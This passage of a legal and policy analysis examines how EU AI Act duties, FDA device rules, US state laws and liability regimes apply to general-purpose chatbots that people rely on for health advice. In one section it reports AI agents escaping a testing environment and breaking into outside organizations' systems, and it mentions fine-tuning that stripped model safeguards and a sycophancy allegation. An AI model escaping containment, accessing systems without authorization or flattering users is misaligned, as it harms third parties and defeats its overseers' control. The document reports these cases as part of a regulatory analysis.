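If the developer offered a chatbot for any task and never excluded CV screening, paragraph 12 could still make the system high-risk, because of recruitment rather than health. Article 9 would then require the developer to manage the risks of the chatbot's intended purpose, which, judging by the advertisement, includes health questions. The woman would gain some protection because the developer had failed to exclude recruiters. A competitor that ran the same advertisement but consistently banned Annex III uses would have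 no such duty towards her.

The remaining route is Article 6(1), through medical device law. Whether a product is a medical device also depends on the purpose its manufacturer intended. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that a system for recording brain activity was not a medical device if its manufacturer had not intended it for medical use. In 2017 it held that software with a function that uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions is a medical device in respect of that function, but the software in that case was for hospital doctors and had a plainly medical purpose.

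If a developer added an interaction checker to its chatbot and promoted it to patients, the situation would be close to the 2017 case. Most software that informs treatment decisions needs an outside assessment under the device rules, so the checker would probably also be high-risk under the AI Act from August 2028. A developer that only lets its chatbot answer the question can more easily argue that it has not made a medical device, although its advertisement weakens that argument. The rules therefore give developers some reason to avoid promoting the check that would have protected the woman.

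## What the EU AI Act requires of general-purpose model providers

The EU AI Act's strictest duties would probably not have protected the woman on warfarin, because ordinary health questions fall outside the Act's high-risk list. But the company behind her chatbot also developed its underlying model. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties under the Act. Most must keep certain documents and share some of them. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, including those from uses they never intended.

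### What providers must put in writing

Under Article 53, a provider must write technical documentation for its model and keep it up to date. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, beginning with the tasks the model is intended to perform, the kinds of AI systems that companies can build it into, and the acceptable use policies that apply to it. The list also covers the model's architecture, training data, computing power and energy consumption.

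The provider must also prepare information for companies that want to build the model into their own products. Annex XII repeats the items on intended tasks, suitable systems and acceptable use, and adds details such as how the model works with other software and how much text it can take in at once. The information must give these companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, though the provider can protect its trade secrets.

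Most large developers meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document drafted by independent experts for the European Commission and published in July 2025. Its transparency chapter includes a form with an "intended uses" section, where a developer may describe either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts or prohibits. The form suggests about 200 words for this section. A developer could therefore complete it by summarizing its usage policy, without stating what the model is for.

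| Document | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information for companies building on the model (Annex XII) | Those companies |
| Summary of the training content | Everyone |
| Safety framework and model reports, for models with systemic risk | The AI Office; the public gets summaries where these help to assess or reduce risk |

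Ordinary users have no right to see the first two documents, the ones that describe intended tasks. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing this information but does not require it. The woman can read a usage policy or a system card only because her chatbot's developer has chosen to publish one. A pharmacy chain that licensed the model would learn about the model's limits, but Article 53 does not require the chain to tell its customers.

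The unpublished documents could still matter in a dispute. If a developer listed health information as an intended task in its technical documentation but disclaimed medical advice in its terms, a regulator could use the documentation to challenge the disclaimer. A claimant might also obtain the documentation through a disclosure order under the new Product Liability Directive.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both sets of documentation if they publish the model's weights, architecture and information on its use. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

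### How providers must look for systemic risk

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must test these models, including through adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

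A provider cannot limit its Article 55 assessment of systemic risks to the model's stated purpose. The article covers risks from the development, sale or use of a model, and does not restrict use to intended use. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

The Code's safety and security chapter sets out a procedure for this. The developer first lists risks of those five types that its model could create, using what it knows about the model, similar models and past incidents. It then examines what the risks might come from, including capabilities such as writing malicious software, tendencies such as making up facts, and circumstances such as the number of users and the tools the model can operate. From this the developer decides which risks are systemic. For each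 one, it runs tests, estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and compares the result with limits it set in advance.

A developer's tests should reflect how people are likely to use the model, including known uses of similar models that the developer can't rule out for its own. Before release, the developer must also send the AI Office a report describing how it expects people to use the model. OpenAI could hardly leave health out of such a report, given its published usage figures.

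The Code also requires developers to assign responsibility for these risks within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Naming an owner for each risk makes it harder for a company to claim later that nobody was responsible for a known problem.

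### Whether everyday reliance is a systemic risk

Developers that follow the safety chapter must treat four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The four do not include bad medical advice or emotional dependence.

Harmful manipulation comes closest, but the Code describes it as the *strategic* distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. A wrong answer about ibuprofen isn't strategic, and a chatbot's tendency to agree with lonely people usually isn't either. That tendency would look more like manipulation if Florida proved its allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be sycophantic so that people would keep talking to it.

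A developer can also include other kinds of reliance in its own list of systemic risks. The Code's broad risk types include public health, and it gives public mental health as a further example. A developer that found signs of unhealthy attachment in more than a million users a week should at least consider whether this is a systemic risk.

A developer might reasonably conclude that wrong answers about drugs are not a systemic risk, because the Act requires such a risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and weak models give wrong answers about drugs more often. But people rely on a model partly because it is capable. A chatbot that is nearly always right about medicines attracts more patients and gives them less reason to check its answers, so its rare errors may hurt more people than the frequent errors of a chatbot nobody trusts. This argument fits the Act's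 definition, which also refers to a model's reach, but the Code does little to make developers accept it. Developers first decide for themselves whether the risk is systemic, and the AI Office would have to challenge that decision.

The reporting duty is more likely to cover a case like the woman's. Serious incidents include those that "directly or indirectly" lead to a death or to serious harm to a person's health, and a stomach bleed that puts someone in hospital should qualify. Under the Code, a developer that learns its model was involved has 10 days to send a first report of a death and 15 days for serious harm to health. These reports go to the authorities, so other users might not hear of the danger. The developer also may not learn of the injury unless the patient or her doctor complains.

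### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The European Commission could not penalize model providers during the first year the rules applied. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing and require measures to reduce risk. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

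The European Commission says the AI Office prefers "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The Commission also reports that most relevant providers have signed the Code. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that it does.

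The Commission first used its new powers within weeks. In August, it demanded information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright from leading developers, which it did not name, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who told journalists in September that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order".

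He was responding to incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report, describes two. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent the companies formal requests. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies, perhaps because at least one of these agents was still in testing.

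In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists questions about how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month. The Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider or recalled a model so far.

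None of the reported requests is about people relying on a chatbot for health, legal or emotional matters. The closest is the October batch, which also covered "monitoring how models are used", according to the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen. Starting with agents that attack other companies' systems makes sense, but it means nobody has tested whether a 200-word description of intended uses satisfies Article 53, or whether a developer may leave people's reliance on its model for health matters out of its risk assessment.

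Another weakness is that the AI Office depends heavily on what developers tell it. Uuk also summarizes an open letter in which several campaign groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, such as their test results. The EU would need the same capacity to check their usage figures, which outsiders can't check either.

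### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

A company that fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on the company's own examples, may become the provider of a new general-purpose model. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models.

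Hardly any customer will reach this threshold. If the pharmacy chain fine-tuned a model of 100 billion parameters on 50 million tokens, or word fragments, from its pharmacists' conversations, the training would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, using the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. If the original model took 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴, more than 100,000 times what the chain used. The original developer would therefore remain the only provider of the model, although the chain would be the provider of its assistant.

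Above the threshold, the new provider's documentation duties cover only its own changes. It would describe the new training data and any new intended tasks, and could rely on the original documents for the rest. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one would too, and the new provider would also have to comply with Article 55.

Computing power is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Even fine-tuning on ordinary data weakened the safeguards somewhat. The pharmacy chain could therefore unintentionally make the model more likely to approve dangerous drug combinations, yet acquire no duties as a model provider. The Commission had a practical reason for setting a high threshold, since a lower one would have required thousands of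 small companies to document models whose original training they know little about.

A developer's statement can also move the duties to someone else. If a developer clearly excludes distribution and use of its model in the EU, and a company builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. An authority can verify an exclusion based on place far more easily than one based on purpose.

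### The ban on intimate images and child abuse material

Since 2 December 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has prohibited certain AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that generate or alter child sexual abuse material. The prohibition applies to systems rather than models, and documentation alone is not enough to comply with it.

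A provider breaks the rule if such material is its system's intended purpose. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it also breaks the rule with a system meant for something else if all of the following are true:

- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
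- A user can get that outcome "without requiring significant technical modification".
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

A provider must meet both parts of the last condition. On this wording, a company with good filters would still break the rule if it ignored reports of people getting around them. For this one harm, the ban restores the duty to act on known misuse that lawmakers dropped along with the Council's 2022 exclusion clause.

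Recital 12 of the European Union's amending law explains that adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material in the specific case. Its examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse and restricting use. A usage policy can therefore be one of the safeguards, but it could not be the only one for a system that readily produces the material, because the article also requires technical measures.

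The word "demonstrably" suggests that a provider needs test results, not just a description of its filters. The recital's phrase "sufficiently reduce" is more lenient than the article's requirement that safeguards "reliably prevent" the material. A court would probably not treat a single failure as a breach, but it would have to decide how many failures are too many.

| Situation | Likely position of the provider |
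|---|---|
| An app advertised for undressing people in photographs | Covered, because this is its purpose |
| A general image generator whose filter fails whenever users reword the request | Covered if better safeguards were reasonable |
| A general image generator with strong, tested filters that fails once, after which the provider fixes the gap | Probably not covered |
| An open model that someone else retrains to remove its safeguards | Probably not covered if this took significant technical modification |

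A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system to make such material. Someone who uses a poorly protected image generator to design furniture does not break it, even though the generator's provider may be breaking the law.

National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, and people can complain to them or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, well above the maximum for model providers. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that small companies face the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with €2 million in turnover could be fined at most €140,000. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027 and will not be binding.

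### Why the ban depends on safeguards

A ban based only on intended purpose would have missed the best-known case, which involved Grok, the general-purpose chatbot built into the social network X. Early in 2026, people used Grok to make large numbers of sexualized deepfakes, some of them of children. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, writes that it drew more public attention than any of the small, dubious apps made for this purpose. The Commission responded by investigating X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

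A ban based on capability alone would have been too broad, since almost any good image generator can draw a naked body. Lawmakers state in recital 12 that providers may continue developing the technical ability to generate images. Asking whether the provider could reasonably have prevented a foreseeable output separates careless general-purpose products from careful ones, regardless of how the provider describes them.

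Open models were the hardest case. Köver reports that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned that holding their developers liable for every conceivable misuse would cripple open research and leave the market to a few large companies. Under the new rules, someone who deliberately removes the safeguards from an open model is responsible for the result. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) would prefer the rules to cover the misuse of open models as well.

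Shultz and colleagues also show that a duty on providers may achieve little by itself. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography, though only eight had manipulated images online at the time. Most of the harm was on small sites, often outside the EU, whose owners are unlikely to heed recital 12. The researchers therefore want duties for app stores, payment companies and web hosts too.

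### Whether the rule could work for other harms

The ban's structure is attractive for other foreseeable uses because it avoids the argument about what a general-purpose product is for. A similar rule for medicines might prohibit a chatbot that foreseeably and repeatedly tells users that dangerous drug combinations are safe, if its provider has no reasonable safeguards. A "not medical advice" disclaimer in the terms would hardly matter. The provider would have to show that it had checked common combinations and corrected reported errors.

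But the ban works partly for reasons that don't apply to this harm. A realistic intimate image made without consent is wrong whoever asks for it, so blocking it deprives honest users of very little. Ibuprofen is fine for most people, and a chatbot that avoided the subject would fail to help them. The answer becomes dangerous only when combined with a fact about the woman that she may not have mentioned.

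"Reproducible" also means something different for a patient than for someone trying to get past a filter. If a filter stops 95 percent of attempts to make a forbidden image, someone who tries 50 times still has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), so anyone determined enough can reproduce the outcome. The woman asks once and doesn't want the bad answer. If the chatbot gets her question wrong once in 10,000 times, she could not reproduce the error if she tried, but it will still reach some users. A rule for medicines would therefore need to set a maximum error rate across all users instead of relying on reproducibility.

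The approach would suit harms that a system can recognize in a single answer and for which good safeguards already exist, such as approving a drug combination that standard patient leaflets warn against or giving a method of suicide to someone who has just described a plan. It would work poorly for emotional dependence, where the damage comes from months of messages that may each be harmless. Legal advice falls in between, because a filter can catch an invented court case but not an otherwise sensible answer that overlooks a local deadline.

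Lawmakers have so far kept the test narrow, and purpose still matters for criminal offences. In June 2026 they provisionally agreed on new criminal rules for child sexual abuse material. According to INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), these rules cover AI systems "specifically designed or adapted" to produce such material. A fine of up to 7 percent of turnover would also be severe for an honest mistake in advice about a painkiller, so a similar rule for health advice would probably need lower fines and a clearer standard for adequate safeguards.

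## Which obligations should follow from foreseeable reliance

The EU's ban on intimate images and child abuse material requires developers to guard against one foreseeable use, however they describe their products. Lawmakers have more options for health, legal and emotional reliance. They could accept the developer's stated use, hold the developer to its own advertising, require it to monitor what people do and respond, forbid particular uses, make it pay for more of the injuries, or combine these approaches.

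### Letting the stated use decide

If a product's stated use determines its legal category, a company knows before launch what it must test, and a start-up can avoid an expensive review by offering something modest. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) defends this approach for mental health chatbots, arguing that they are not medical devices because they offer general coping skills and are not presented as treatments for any condition. A company that wants to sell a treatment can say so and submit to review, as the makers of Rejoyn, an app for major depression, did.

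Whether a product is a medical device under US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules depends on its intended use, and makers of riskier devices need the agency's permission to sell them. Under 21 CFR 801.4 (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*, 2021), intended use refers to the company's "objective intent", which the FDA can infer from the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution as well as from the company's statements. Those circumstances include the company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose that its labels and advertising don't mention.

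The rule has an exception for off-label use, meaning use for a purpose the FDA has not authorized. The agency will not treat a company as intending a new use *solely* because it knows that health care providers use its device that way. In the Federal Register (2021), the FDA confirmed that the exception covers only products that companies already sell lawfully for at least one medical use. So it protects the maker of an authorized heart monitor when doctors find another use for it, but not the developer of a chatbot that has no authorization for any medical use and whose users are mostly patients.

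The FDA also refused to consider only promotional claims, because companies could then conceal their intentions with a false label. It cited a 1985 decision in which a federal appeals court treated "incense" marked "not for drug use" as a drug, because the seller meant it as a cocaine substitute. In another case, people sold unlabeled balloons of laughing gas outside a rock concert, and the court thought the missing label might strengthen the case against them. Claims matter more for a product like honey, which has no therapeutic effect of its own.

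A chatbot is not much like any of these products. OpenAI's disclaimer is not a pretense that buyers are expected to see through, and most uses of ChatGPT have nothing to do with medicine. But ChatGPT can do what the disclaimer says it is not intended for, and OpenAI publishes figures on how many people use it that way. Under the FDA's reasoning, OpenAI's knowledge of this use is evidence of intent, though probably not enough by itself, since the agency would otherwise have to regulate search engines too.

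In January 2026 the FDA revised two guidance documents on health software without first asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of that size. One of them, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026), reissued later that month, explains when software that advises on treatment is not a device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from ordinary medical information, support a health professional's decision, and let that professional review the basis for each recommendation so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

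The FDA gives drug interaction alerts as an example of support for a professional's decision, so software that sent such an alert to the nurse in the blood-thinner example could fall outside device law. According to the guidance, software that makes recommendations to patients counts as a device, although the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements against some low-risk products. The distinction makes sense because the nurse can check the alert and the patient usually can't. The user's ability to check an answer is a better guide to danger than the wording of a disclaimer, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot can still argue that it never intended the chatbot to give medical recommendations.

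In practice the FDA has not regulated general-purpose chatbots. Marty Makary, its commissioner at the time, said in January that companies whose software is "simply providing information" can operate without FDA regulation (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA: Nonmedical wearable health data won't face oversight*). Martin (2026), a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that the agency should act against ChatGPT Health as an unregulated device, because its intended use includes diagnosing people from their symptoms and referring them to care. Martin's reading fits the 2021 rule better than Makary's remark does, but following it would be awkward for the FDA, which has little experience approving such products. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found no sign that the agency had authorized any device based on generative AI, though in March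 2026 the agency gave a patient-facing product from the company RecovryAI a status that speeds up review.

Colorado's 2024 AI act went further towards letting a developer's documents determine its obligations. It imposed duties for systems that help make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, but exempted chatbots that provide information and answer questions if they were subject to an accepted use policy prohibiting discriminatory or harmful content. But a chatbot lost the exemption if, once in use, it was a substantial factor in such a decision. The exemption never took effect, because Colorado postponed the act from February to June 2026 and in May replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, due to start in January 2027.

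A rule that depends on stated use rewards developers for writing careful disclaimers. Its defenders can reply that false statements are already illegal and that regulators can check them against other evidence, as the FDA does. But once regulators consider design, advertising and actual use, the stated use is only one piece of evidence among several, which is roughly how it should be treated.

### Making policy, promotion and behaviour agree

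A developer that advertises that its model answers health questions could be required to permit this use in its policy and to train the model to handle such questions as the policy describes. This would be a modest requirement, because the developer would still choose which uses to offer and would only be barred from promoting a use in one place while disclaiming it in another.

The FDA already applies a version of this rule to products for sleep, fitness, stress and similar purposes. Under *General Wellness* (2026), the agency does not intend to examine such products if they are low-risk. A product no longer qualifies if its labelling, advertising, user interface or functions include treatment guidance or refer to specific diseases. The agency also expects marketing to stay within the stated use. A sleep tracker may tell its owner that a professional's evaluation could help, but may not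 name a suspected disease. However, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, the agency also refrains from enforcing the rules against products that relate a healthy lifestyle to living with certain chronic conditions.

A wellness chatbot that approved ibuprofen for someone on warfarin would fall outside the FDA's policy, whatever its terms said, because it would be giving treatment guidance. The policy is useful here because it includes functions, and the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems have no equivalent.

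Regulators could test whether a model's behaviour matches its developer's stated uses. Suppose a developer's policy excludes individual advice on medication, and a tester asks the chatbot 1,000 questions of that kind. If the chatbot answers 12 of them, the developer has an imperfect filter. If it answers 900, the exclusion has little effect in practice, and the regulator should treat medication advice as something the developer offers.

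A developer could satisfy this consistency rule by advertising and permitting health answers, even if the answers were dangerously bad. It could also comply by refusing every health question. Consistency therefore can't be the only duty, but it would make the other duties easier to apply, because a developer that openly offers health answers couldn't contest a lawsuit by arguing that users weren't supposed to ask for them. The rule would also place little burden on honest developers. OpenAI, for example, would mainly have to reconcile terms that forbid using output for medical decisions about a person with a product called ChatGPT Health.

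### Monitoring use and responding to it

A developer that runs its own chatbot can observe how people use it, whereas stated uses and advertisements are guesses about what people will do. When the developer sees that a risky use is common, it can support that use with better information, block it, or redesign the product. OpenAI has done some of this voluntarily by building ChatGPT Health and sending conversations that show acute distress to a more careful model.

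Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, recommend that developers identify reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses of their models, and track important risks even when they can't yet measure them. They treat both as minimum expectations, but following the profile is voluntary.

California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, makes part of this approach compulsory. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Because that definition depends on what a system can do, it probably includes some general-purpose chatbots that their developers never promoted as companions. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. From July 2027, they must also report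 each year how many referrals they made. An injured user can sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

A count of referrals shows that a safeguard ran but not whether it helped. A chatbot with many referrals might be unusually careful or might have many users in distress. A better report would also give the rate at which the chatbot missed signs of danger in tests and describe what the operator changed as a result.

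Device law has a longer tradition of monitoring. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and the FDA can require them to track a device's performance after release. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate generative AI devices, including how to monitor them after release. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the paper received hundreds of comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the FDA's idea of classifying risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Those two criteria would also suit products outside device law, since a chatbot that answers a question about ibuprofen deserves less scrutiny than one that orders the drug.

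It is hard to decide when a developer must act, because a duty to respond to every risk it notices would be endless, and a duty to respond only to "serious" risks would let the developer decide which ones count. Comparing the burden of a safeguard with the harm it prevents gives a more definite test, provided that the burden includes the good answers users lose.

### What a safeguard costs and saves

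American courts have long used this kind of comparison in negligence cases. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a barge owner was careless to skip a precaution if it cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the resulting loss. The same method works for a chatbot if it also accounts for the value of good answers lost to the precaution and what users do when they get no approval.

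Suppose that in the earlier example about combining medicines, the chatbot gets the million questions over a year instead of a month, 50,000 of them about dangerous combinations, and everyone again follows its answers. Suppose also that each person who takes a dangerous combination has a 2 percent chance of an injury that costs $60,000, which is an average cost of $1,200 per person. If the chatbot wrongly approves 1 percent of the dangerous combinations, 500 people take one, and the expected harm is $600,000 a year.

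The developer could add a check against a standard list of interactions for $200,000 a year. The check catches 90 percent of the errors and sends those users to a pharmacist. It also sends 2 percent of the other 950,000 users to a pharmacist unnecessarily. If a good answer is worth $5 to the person who gets it, those 19,000 false alarms cost $95,000, bringing the total cost to $295,000.

Let *e* be the share of dangerous combinations that the chatbot wrongly approves, and *u* the share of users who take a dangerous combination anyway when the chatbot refers them elsewhere or refuses to answer. The net value of the check in dollars is:

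0.9 × 50,000 × *e* × (1 − *u*) × 1,200 − 295,000

If the developer instead refuses all questions about combining medicines, it removes the chatbot's errors but leaves all 50,000 people to decide for themselves, and 950,000 people lose a good answer. The net value of refusing is:

50,000 × (*e* − *u*) × 1,200 − 950,000 × 5

| Error rate (*e*) | Users who go ahead anyway (*u*) | Net value of the check | Net value of refusing |
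|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | −$243,700 | −$7.69 million |
| 1% | 5% | +$218,000 | −$7.15 million |
| 1% | 50% | −$25,000 | −$34.15 million |
| 15% | 5% | +$7.4 million | +$1.25 million |

With *u* at 5 percent, the check is worth doing once the error rate exceeds about 0.6 percent. Refusing is better than doing nothing only when the error rate exceeds about 12.9 percent, and even then the check is better than refusing. A weak model could have an error rate of 15 percent, given GPT-5.6-terra's results on painkiller doses.

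The third row applies to people who can't easily reach a pharmacist. If half of them take the combination anyway, referring them elsewhere prevents too few injuries to justify the false alarms. A developer could have the chatbot name the bleeding risk when it declines to help, which should lower *u* and make the check worthwhile again.

The calculation also depends on how severe the injuries are. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the check pays for itself only if the average injury costs at least about $345,000. A court or regulator would disagree with a developer about several of these inputs, particularly the $5 figure. But the developer can measure the error rate and the false-alarm rate before release, and a rule could require it to do so and keep the results.

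### Restricting particular uses

Legislators may prohibit some uses because they consider them too dangerous to leave to each developer's judgment. A prohibition is also easier for the public to understand than a duty of reasonable care, and a regulator can enforce it before anyone is hurt.

In August 2025, Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work and for tasks such as keeping notes, which in some cases requires the client's consent. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions by itself or communicate therapeutically with clients. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

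The act clearly covers a company that sells an "AI therapist". It is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot that someone talks to about depression. The act defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental health, but exempts peer support and self-help materials that do not purport to be therapy. A developer will say that its chatbot offers conversation, not therapy, which again raises the question of how much weight the developer's stated use should carry.

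The FDA's outside advisers had similar concerns when they considered a hypothetical prescription therapy chatbot for a patient with major depression who did not want traditional therapy. According to RAPS's *FDA questions on GenAI-enabled chatbots*, they were hesitant to recommend it without a clinician's oversight for higher-risk patients, including children and people at risk of suicide. Their position is more selective than Illinois's because it leaves room for use by adults with milder problems.

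California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars companies that develop or deploy AI from using terms, in advertising or in the product's functions, that imply the AI has a health care licence or that a licensed person is providing its advice. The boards that license health professionals can enforce the law. A chatbot that introduces itself as a doctor breaks it, even if the terms of service state that it is not one. The law does not prevent a chatbot from telling a user that ibuprofen is safe, as long as it doesn't claim any credentials.

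AB 489 therefore would not have prevented her injury, but it also takes nothing useful away from anyone. Illinois's law might prevent more harm, but it certainly risks causing more, because some people who lose a chatbot will get no other support. Nobody has measured well whether people who use chatbots for therapy would be better off without them. A legislature that bans a use before measuring this should at least require a review after a few years. Bans make most sense where a wrong answer is often disastrous and most users have a better alternative, which is true of emergencies in places with a working ambulance service but not of ordinary loneliness.

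### Widening liability

Liability lets courts deal with uses that legislators did not think to list, and it compensates the injured person. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products under federal law, settling the dispute over whether chatbots are products. People could sue developers over defective designs, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. Deployers would be liable in a developer's place if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. The bill, which has not become law, would also restrict contract terms that waive or unreasonably limit liability.

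For the woman on warfarin, the bill would mainly remove the argument that a chatbot is a service. She would still have to prove a defect, and most of its rules on safer designs and warnings resemble those many state courts already apply.

The 2026 discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That fits a case where an AI agent breaks into another company's computers. The draft would be little help to a user who followed a chatbot's advice and hurt herself, since she is not a third party.

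The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, proposed the most demanding rule in 2023, when it asked the EU to impose strict liability on general-purpose AI systems. It defined these to include systems above 10²³ computing operations. Fernandez (2023) gives three reasons in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*. Injured people can't get the evidence to prove carelessness. Judges can't determine how careful a developer should have been, because even experts struggle to explain why a model produced a particular output. And developers use disclaimers to push responsibility onto smaller companies that build on their models and know less about them.

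Fernandez also relies on an economic argument about activity levels. Under a negligence rule, a careful driver pays nothing for the accidents that careful driving still causes, so she has no reason to drive less. Strict liability makes her pay for those accidents too, so she may drive less. Strict liability for chatbots would discourage developers from offering uses that remain dangerous despite every reasonable precaution.

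A weakness of this argument is that a developer does not collect the full value of its good answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in the second row of the table the developer earns 50 cents from an answer worth $5 to the user, and that strict liability makes it pay for injuries caused by its wrong approvals but not for injuries to people who go ahead after a refusal or referral.

| Developer's choice | Annual cost to it without liability | Annual cost to it under strict liability | Net value to everyone |
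|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $600,000 | $0 |
| Add the check | $209,500 | $269,500 | +$218,000 |
| Refuse all such questions | $500,000 | $500,000 | −$7.15 million |

Without liability, the developer does nothing. Under strict liability, it adds the check, which is the best outcome for everyone. But if no workable check exists, strict liability makes refusing $100,000 cheaper for the developer than answering, even though everyone else loses far more when it refuses. A negligence rule would avoid this result if the court counted the lost answers, because the developer would not be careless for continuing to answer, but the remaining victims would go uncompensated.

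Strict liability is therefore most attractive for errors that developers already know how to prevent, such as approving a combination that standard leaflets warn against. The EU's new Product Liability Directive comes close to this by requiring a defect but not fault. Fernandez wrote before EU lawmakers adopted it, and some of her concerns about evidence are less pressing now that courts can order disclosure and presume a defect. Making developers liable for every bad outcome, even without a defect, would be hard to justify for a product whose answers mostly help people.

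### Almost any use is foreseeable

Developers are right that if foreseeability alone created a duty to prevent harm, the duty would have no limit, because people ask general-purpose chatbots about everything. Product liability law already requires a defect in addition to foreseeability.

Foreseeability should be the start of the inquiry into a developer's obligations. The developer should consider how many people ask, how often the model is wrong, how severe the harm is, and whether a safeguard would do more good than harm. These factors can conflict. Suppose a chatbot gets only 1,000 questions a year about a dangerous situation and wrongly reassures 1 percent of the people who ask. If those ten people lose an average of $1,200 each, the expected loss is $12,000, and a $200,000 safeguard would cost far more than that. If the subject is poisonous mushrooms, each person has a 10 percent chance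 of dying, and a life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is $10 million, far more than the safeguard costs.

A developer's obligations should also depend on which uses it advertises. It can fairly bear a stricter duty for an advertised use than for one people discovered themselves, because it invited the advertised use and earns money from it. Developers could then limit their exposure without relying on fine print, by no longer advertising the use.

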